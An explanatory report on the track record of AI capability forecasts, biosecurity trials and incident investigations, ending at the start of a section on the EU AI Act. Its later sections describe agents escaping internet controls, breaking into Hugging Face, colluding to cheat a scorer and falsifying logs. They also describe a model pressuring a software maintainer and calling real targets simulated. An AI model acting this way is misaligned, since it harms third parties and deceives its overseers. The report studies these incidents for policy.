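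Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument about the physical world in a podcast interview in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun thought that no text explains this, since everybody knows it, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however large. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering the question correctly. Text about that exact example wasn't necessary, because people write a great deal about trays, carts and things that slide. One right answer about a table doesn't refute LeCun's wider view that machines need to learn from more than text to act sensibly in the world.

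In *The Economist* in June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described asking GPT-3 questions that have no answer, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. The model supplied a date, and Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea how little it knew. But the failure depended partly on the prompt. Other users got GPT-3 to reject many such questions by warning it that some would be nonsense. In an interview about a year later, Hofstadter said that progress in AI had shaken his basic beliefs and frightened him.

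In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on his midterm exam, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet money that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A that March, about two months into the six-year bet. Caplan then gave it a new exam, which it could not have seen, and it got another A.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, looked at problems from FrontierMath before Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, and expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years. A few weeks later o3 scored about a quarter on the benchmark, but this did not yet contradict him, because the problems he had seen were among the hardest in the set. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. That was 22 months after the benchmark was introduced, sooner than he had predicted.

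### The long argument about planning

Claims about planning are more instructive, because the critics built a test, published it and kept using it. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University tests models on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks one move at a time. A program can check whether each plan works.

In *PlanBench* (2022), Kambhampati's group called language models "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions and change. They limited that verdict to the models of the time and offered their benchmark as a way to measure progress. A later version of the paper added GPT-4, which still failed most types of test.

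*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that the best ordinary language model by then, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems. The researchers thought it was retrieving something close to an answer from its training data rather than working out the plan. They tested this with Mystery Blocksworld, a logically identical puzzle that replaces the familiar words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones. The new words should barely affect a planner that reasons, yet models did far worse. Even when the researchers put a dictionary in the prompt, so that a model only had to translate the puzzle back and solve it, GPT-4 reached only 10%.

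The same paper tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved nearly all the ordinary problems but only about half of the disguised ones. By November 2025, a paper by other researchers, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, had compared newer models with specialised planning software on much larger puzzles, with up to 477 blocks.

Kambhampati's group was right about the models it tested, and the Mystery experiment was strong evidence. The problem was titles such as "LLMs can't plan", which readers could take to mean a permanent limit. The group's 2024 paper gave systems like o1 a separate name, large reasoning models. On that reading, the older models never learned to plan, and a new kind of model did. The distinction would help little to an official writing a rule, since the same companies sell both kinds to the same customers.

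### Dismissals that came late

By 2025, critics could have learned from many failed claims. That July, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress on open mathematical problems. Few others did, according to Todd. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". The mathematical results of autumn 2026 proved Schmidt right.

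Some much shorter forecasts also failed. On 19 November 2026 a fellow guest at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether AI would still need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things. He woke the next morning to news of a proof, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls. Anthropic's models had written it in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. (His title mocks a 2021 description of language models as parrots that string words together by chance.)

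### What the sceptics reply

Sceptics can object that the models were trained on the test. LeCun's question about the table and Hofstadter's about the bridge became famous, so people discussed the right answers online, and later models were trained on those discussions. A correct answer to either question from a 2024 model therefore proves very little. Caplan's second exam addressed this objection on a small scale, and mathematicians have since addressed it on a larger one.

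In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and gave everyone about a week to solve them with AI. Scientific American's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet* called the results mixed and concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. The organisers gave a second batch of ten problems to four AI systems and had anonymous specialists grade the answers, with results in June. Nature describes this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Proofs of famous open problems are even stronger evidence of mathematical ability, since no one had an answer for the models to memorise.

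A more durable objection is that models are brittle, meaning a small change in a task can make them fail. The clearest demonstration is Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the words in block-stacking puzzles but not their logic. The effect was smaller in o1 than in earlier models, but o1 still solved nearly all of the original puzzles and only about half of the reworded ones. Brittleness matters more to a hospital that needs the right answer every time than to a criminal who can try a hundred times and use the one attempt that works.

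Language models also still make things up in fluent prose. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) lists things that smart people can usually do and machines still struggle with, and his first example is not making things up. Hofstadter's 2022 example was an error of this kind. Software can catch such errors in a proof, but a reader may miss an invented court case or medical dose.

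Marcus combined several of these replies in October 2026, the day after OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), he complains that OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the model had failed. He writes that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or it could depend on checking software and artificial training data and be useless outside mathematics.

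This is a fair point about generality, and outsiders need the failure rate to judge cost and reliability. But a valid proof still refutes the claim that AI could not do the mathematics, however many attempts failed before it.

Aaronson has less patience with sceptics who change their test after each success. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most cautious colleagues would have told people to start worrying when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved Clay Millennium Problems. Both happened in 2026, and some people responded that nobody had ever denied they would. His complaint is fair against anyone who named those events as warning signs and then ignored them, but it doesn't count against Bender and Koller's view of meaning, which they stated from the start.

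### Predictions that were too high

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus makes this remark the centrepiece of his collection in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2021 and long afterwards. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images and was wrong about the timing.

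He overlooked the difference between tasks and occupations, which also appeared in the researchers' surveys. Radiologists read scans, but they also decide which scan a patient needs, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the result. A hospital could still need radiologists even if a model matched them at reading scans.

Company leaders have made similar claims about programmers. In April 2025 Schmidt said the industry believed AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within one year. In the same remarks, he expected AI to match the very best graduate students in mathematics within the year. The first forecast greatly overestimated how many programmers AI would replace, but the one about mathematics was roughly right.

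Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's website for tracking bold public predictions, counts this as a miss. That verdict depends on whose code is included. Amodei said later that year that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic, where programmers had the best tools and strong reasons to use them. It was still wrong about programmers in general, and most people would have understood it to be about them.

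Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The same website marks this as a miss, although Altman said only that it might happen, and some agents did well. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes software, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025, but agents for everyday errands, such as booking travel, had trouble attracting users.

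Elon Musk's claim is less open to interpretation. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His first deadline was 20 months away when he set it, and the new one, set more than two years later, was 16 months away. Marcus offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply. He also accuses Musk of making predictions that push up his companies' share prices.

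That is a reason to discount a company leader's dates, but it doesn't show by how much. Todd found that most of the leaders' recent six-month promises were met no more than a year late. Allowing an extra year would have been far too little for Hinton, who had no product to sell and whose five-year prediction is still unmet after more than ten years.

### How AI 2027 has fared

The most detailed aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027, then takes over AI research and develops into superintelligence before the year ends. The scenario includes dozens of figures and dates so that people can check them later.

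Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made the first check of their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimate that by early 2026 the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, twelve months of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months in reality. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, or sixteen months.

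The scenario was too fast on some measures and too slow on others. It predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a rise of about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion when the scenario predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, according to Todd, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company.

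The overall grade also depends on how the graders combine these results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking the median of individual predictions gave 84%. The result for programming time horizons similarly depends on which forecast they are compared with. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of a curve that the group had published by mistake.

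Events moved at two thirds or three quarters of the speed the scenario predicted, so it was still too fast. Todd nevertheless ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario described the single course of events that its writers considered most likely, and they thought the median outcome would come later.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have revised their own forecasts. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that little had changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

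Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

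METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated from its estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

They then forecast from the new figure in several ways. One method extends recent growth in "research taste", an AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that match METR's figure, the median moved to February 2027.

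Several methods point to similar dates, but most of them draw on data about a single company, so their agreement is less convincing than if they had used separate evidence. METR also only guessed at AI's share of the acceleration. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had been wrong.

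Other forecasters changed their forecasts in the same fortnight. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many of these people were responding to METR's report, so their forecasts do not independently confirm one another.

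### When ability and economic effect separate

Programmers can misjudge whether AI helps them, even though they use it more than almost anyone. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. After finishing, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

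The result applies to expert developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. They knew the code so well that an AI assistant could add little, and they spent time checking and correcting its work. During the same months, METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete, were growing quickly. A model can get much better at self-contained test tasks and still slow down an expert who has to fit its output into a large project.

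METR later repeated the trial and reported in February 2026 that AI now seemed to save time. Developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with it and new recruits about 4% faster, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Many developers had also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. That probably removed some of the work AI helps with most, so METR thought the real gain was larger. The trials are also a reason for caution about the forecast based on Anthropic employees' own estimates. Lifland and colleagues accept that such estimates may be too high.

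AI's effect on the wider economy has grown more slowly than the models' capabilities. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual share was higher, at 5.7%, but still small. If AI cut the time for each of those tasks by a fifth, total working time would fall by only 1.1%, which economists could easily miss among everything else that affects output.

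In September 2026, Marcus cited weak new estimates of total factor productivity from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Total factor productivity is the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. He concluded that AI had barely affected the world economy. Meanwhile, AI companies' revenue had beaten nearly every forecast, since customers can pay for a tool well before they reorganise their work around it.

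Marcus uses the economic figures to argue against extravagant predictions such as Musk's. They are the right evidence for judging predictions about the economy, but weak evidence of what models can do. The best FrontierMath score more than doubled in nine months while productivity stayed flat. An official who relied on productivity statistics to tell whether models had become powerful would find out years late. A minister could just as easily make the opposite mistake by hearing about the mathematical proofs in autumn 2026 and budgeting for mass unemployment by spring, which assumes that firms adopt AI as fast as laboratories improve it.

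### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

A list of predictions can easily make either the low forecasters or the high ones look wrong, depending on which predictions it includes. Todd reviewed forecasts from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions and counted four as misses, all of them too high. The fifth, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was correct.

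Both tallies can be accurate, because the compilers chose different predictions. Todd looked mostly at numerical forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. The website collects the "loudest" predictions, and people get attention by promising a lot very soon. Even if its five settled cases were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

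Selective memory can distort a list much more than that. Suppose experts make 1,000 predictions about AI and 200 of them fail. Writers remember 90% of the failures, since a confident mistake makes a good story, but only 5% of the successes. A list built from what they remember will contain 180 failures and 40 successes, which is a failure rate of 82% when the true rate is 20%.

The wording of claims adds a further bias. A claim that models will never do something can be proved false but never proved true, so every settled claim of that form is a failure. Hardly anyone quotes correct forecasts that something won't happen, so such lists leave them out. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025), for example, predicted with high confidence that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year, and it did not.

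The individual cases still help show how people go wrong. Bender and Koller based a prediction about sums on a theory about meaning, and Hinton extrapolated from a task to a profession. But these cases don't show how often experts make such errors. To measure that, someone has to record predictions before the outcomes are known and then score all of them.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Two people with opposite expectations have done this on a small scale. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list the tasks as follows, here in shortened form:

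- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious invention
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
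- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form that software can check

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. A panel that both men accept will decide, and may take months to do so. The judges must ask whether AI could do each task with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built the system.

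Marcus put up $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. In an ordinary wager, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. If all ten tasks were equally hard and unrelated, he would need about an 89% chance on each. But the stakes are weak evidence of what either man believes, because both promised to give their full amount to charity whatever happens, and the bet decides only who picks the charity.

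In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus forecasting site question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Forecasters on the site also thought it 96% likely that AI would do more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. They expected considerable progress but doubted that AI would do eight tasks in three years.

Marcus predicted at the start of 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks that year, and he said he wouldn't be shocked if the number were zero. On 2 September 2026 he put the number solved at "approximately zero". That is one party's opinion, and the judges haven't ruled. He also gave that figure before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem later that month and before the Riemann proof in November.

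The two results help Brundage, but they may not win him any tasks. For the mathematics task, Marcus and Brundage later agreed on a test in which AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields, using only theorems that are in existing formal mathematics libraries or can readily be added to them. A model that writes 17.4 million lines of checkable proof has much of the necessary skill, but nobody has reported running that exact test. The judges might accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Nobel-quality discovery, but they would then have to decide whether Levent Alpöge's part in it counts as little human involvement.

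Several of the other tasks require reliability, because a single invented legal case or software bug can spoil the result. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks. If the judges find that no AI has written a Pulitzer-quality book or an Oscar-quality screenplay by the end of 2027, he will need all eight remaining tasks, including the Nobel-quality discovery.

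## Forecasts, trials and incidents involving dangerous capabilities

If a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, a rule adopted a year late may come after irreversible damage. Regulators therefore worry more about these abilities than about mathematics, where a proof that AI finds thirty years early does no physical harm. But the dangerous abilities are also harder to forecast.

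Forecasters have less evidence about dangerous capabilities than about other capabilities. Few tests of dangerous capabilities are public, because the questions and answers could help an attacker, and companies withhold some of their results. Forecasters can also predict a model's test score exactly and still be wrong about actual harm, because many steps lie between the two. For a novice to make a pathogen with a model's help, the model must give correct advice, and the novice must ask the right questions, notice mistakes, obtain materials and equipment, and do the laboratory work successfully.

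### A virology test that models passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants also estimated how that chance would change if models gained particular abilities, and when models would gain them.

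One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in laboratory work. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%.

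The median expert had put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if models reached this level, five times the original estimate. These two figures show roughly how unlikely the experts thought an early pass was. If the risk is 1.5% when models match the virologists, and 0.3% overall, the chance of their doing so in time can be at most 20%, even if the risk is otherwise zero. (Medians from a group need not fit together exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

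Once o3 had passed the test, the experts' figures implied a risk of about 1.5%. But when the institute asked another 77 people months later about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, their median was again 0.3%. These were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result. The experts may also have imagined that any model able to pass the test would be far more useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be. Lawmakers should be cautious with forecasts of the risk that would follow if models gained a certain ability, since people may judge the ability quite differently once it exists.

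### A laboratory trial that found little benefit

The same summer, a nonprofit called Active Site tested whether models help beginners in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus.

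Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the three main tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

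This time, forecasters overestimated the models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what the 77 forecasters predicted before they knew the result.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
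| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But with only 17 of them, the ranking is uncertain.

The trial is better evidence against the forecast success rates than against the forecast benefit. If the forecast rate of 27% had been right, about 21 people with models would have finished, but only four did. The median forecasts imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial was too small to exclude a ratio that large. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so their finding of "no significant difference" does not show that models made no difference.

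### How both results can be true

The virology test measures whether a model can answer questions written by experts, while the trial measured whether beginners could finish physical work with a model's help. An expert knows what to ask and can often spot a wrong answer, but a beginner may not be able to do either. Two fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model, probably because handling cells and equipment is easier to learn by watching.

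Novices do seem to gain a lot from models when the work is done entirely on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. That fits the idea that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle in the trial.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another obstacle by re-examining the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It studied one task that begins with a planning step on a computer, where a model should be most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had asked for several sets and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded,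 a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when measured against the original 56.

Bad advice therefore explains some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials. If all of them had planned correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that better advice could help more beginners succeed, even if their manual skills stayed the same. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes.

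Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combine biology and programming, and one model wrote working instructions for a laboratory robot. An attacker would still need access to such a robot, so this differs from the case of a beginner working alone.

The forecasters who learned the trial's result expected only slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with access to models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings are a reason to think those figures are too low, but only another trial could show whether they are.

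### Forecasts of hacking scores and company risk levels

For cyberattacks, forecasters at least had Cybench, a public test with earlier scores. The best score was 35% at the start of 2025. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 62%, and the result was 82%. Measured in log-odds, the forecast implied only about half the progress that occurred.

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The levels were low, medium, high and critical, and Epoch AI reports these results:

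| Area | Change by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Acting without human control | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), then average the results. Lower scores are better. The three settled forecasts score 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three related questions are too few to show that the forecasters were bad at predicting such outcomes, but their answers gave an official no useful information.

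A model counted as high risk if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully help someone with only basic training. The 30% forecast came partly from focusing too much on the first criterion. Many forecasters argued that new kinds of threat would be difficult to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But it concludes that GPT-5.2, released after the laboratory trial, met the second criterion.

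The risk level a company assigns to a model depends on judgment as well as measurement, since the company may add safeguards merely because it cannot rule out a danger. Anyone forecasting that level therefore has to predict how cautious the company will be and whether it will keep the same categories.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

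OpenAI allowed an investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but wrongly assumed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained them.

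Earlier tests had mostly scored agents one at a time. In July, agents divided up the work and reached milestones none could have reached alone, so a score for one agent would have understated what the group could do.

The test scores also hid the source of the trouble, because failed tasks look reassuring in a table of results. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were impossible. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198, because agents that could not solve them kept looking for other ways to pass.

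Large deployments can also produce dangerous behavior that small tests miss. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, a test with 50 runs has about a 5% chance of catching it, while a company that launches 10,000 agents should expect it about ten times. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Once agents can communicate, one that finds a way past the controls can share it with others, so the runs no longer fail independently.

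OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", had some warning of it. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. The incident therefore need not have surprised OpenAI as much as it surprised outsiders.

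Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts thought the attack put OpenAI's models at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. At the beginning of 2025, OpenAI had rated its models low in that area, and forecasters thought a rise to medium was only somewhat more likely than not.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an incident while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

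In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

The institute's test was designed to measure whether the model could hack, but it also showed, by accident, how the model behaved when it could affect real people. Most capability forecasts address what a model can do but not how it will behave. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A test that only asks a model which actions would be wrong could therefore miss the problem. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from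 other companies.

Mythos 5 also frequently reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. When a model recognises or suspects a test, testers cannot easily tell how it would act outside one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model excuses it by claiming the situation was simulated.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. That rate also applies only to this test, with the internet on and the safeguards off, so nobody can use it to estimate how often the model would attack someone in ordinary use.

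Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, which the company found by searching its old records. In these cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One case dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A company that reports no incidents may not have done this kind of search.

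### What a rule-maker can learn from each

Unlike trials and incidents, forecasts can inform lawmakers before a capability exists. Experts can also compare possible safeguards against an epidemic, which no trial could do. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models closed and hard to misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

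The size of that reduction is more useful than the percentages themselves. The experts gave a slightly higher risk, 1.5%, to a world in which models match virologists on a test than to one in which half of untrained people can make a dangerous virus. The second world ought to be at least as risky. The difference may be chance, but it suggests that the figures are too rough for officials to use in a precise cost-benefit calculation.

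A trial can correct such guesses because it measures what people manage to do. After seeing the laboratory result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% without, would raise their estimate to 0.7%. They treated the trial as evidence but not as a direct measure of the danger, which also depends on materials, motives and the skills of more experienced people.

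But trials are slow. The participants finished in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the analysis that traced some failures to bad advice followed in November. By then developers had replaced the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. A lawmaker who cites it should say which models it covers.

An incident proves that something can happen under at least one set of conditions. One in July 2026 showed that AI agents could break into another company's systems without a person directing them. But the public facts about an incident rarely show how common the behaviour is or whether it would have occurred with normal safeguards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were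 involved, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. It also wants them to check whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause.

METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its staff and a colleague from Redwood had six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They had so many records that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. About 7% of the records they examined contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified. Government investigators would face the same difficulties. The European Commission gained the power to demand access to such models on 2 August, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The unit responsible had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

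## Laws overtaken by new capabilities

The European Commission proposed its Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and lawmakers had to rework a bill designed for a different kind of AI. The EU published the final law on 12 July 2024. Later changes to AI laws in Europe and the United States are harder to explain, because governments also change laws for reasons unrelated to what models can do.

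### What the 2021 proposal assumed

The European Commission called AI a "fast evolving family of technologies" in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, and wanted a definition that was "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of each use. It would ban a few uses, impose strict duties on high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and require openness about some others. Whether a system counted as high-risk was "based on the intended purpose of the AI system", meaning the use its provider intended.

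The officials took this approach from product safety law, which suits products with a single purpose, such as lifts, better than general-purpose models. Under the 2021 text, a small company that built a ranking tool on someone else's model would probably have had to meet the high-risk duties itself, including documenting the system without knowing how the model was trained.

The proposal didn't mention general-purpose AI, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. Part of the drafters' mistake was to leave out a kind of model that already existed, perhaps because few people outside the field had used one.

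### How general-purpose models entered the Act

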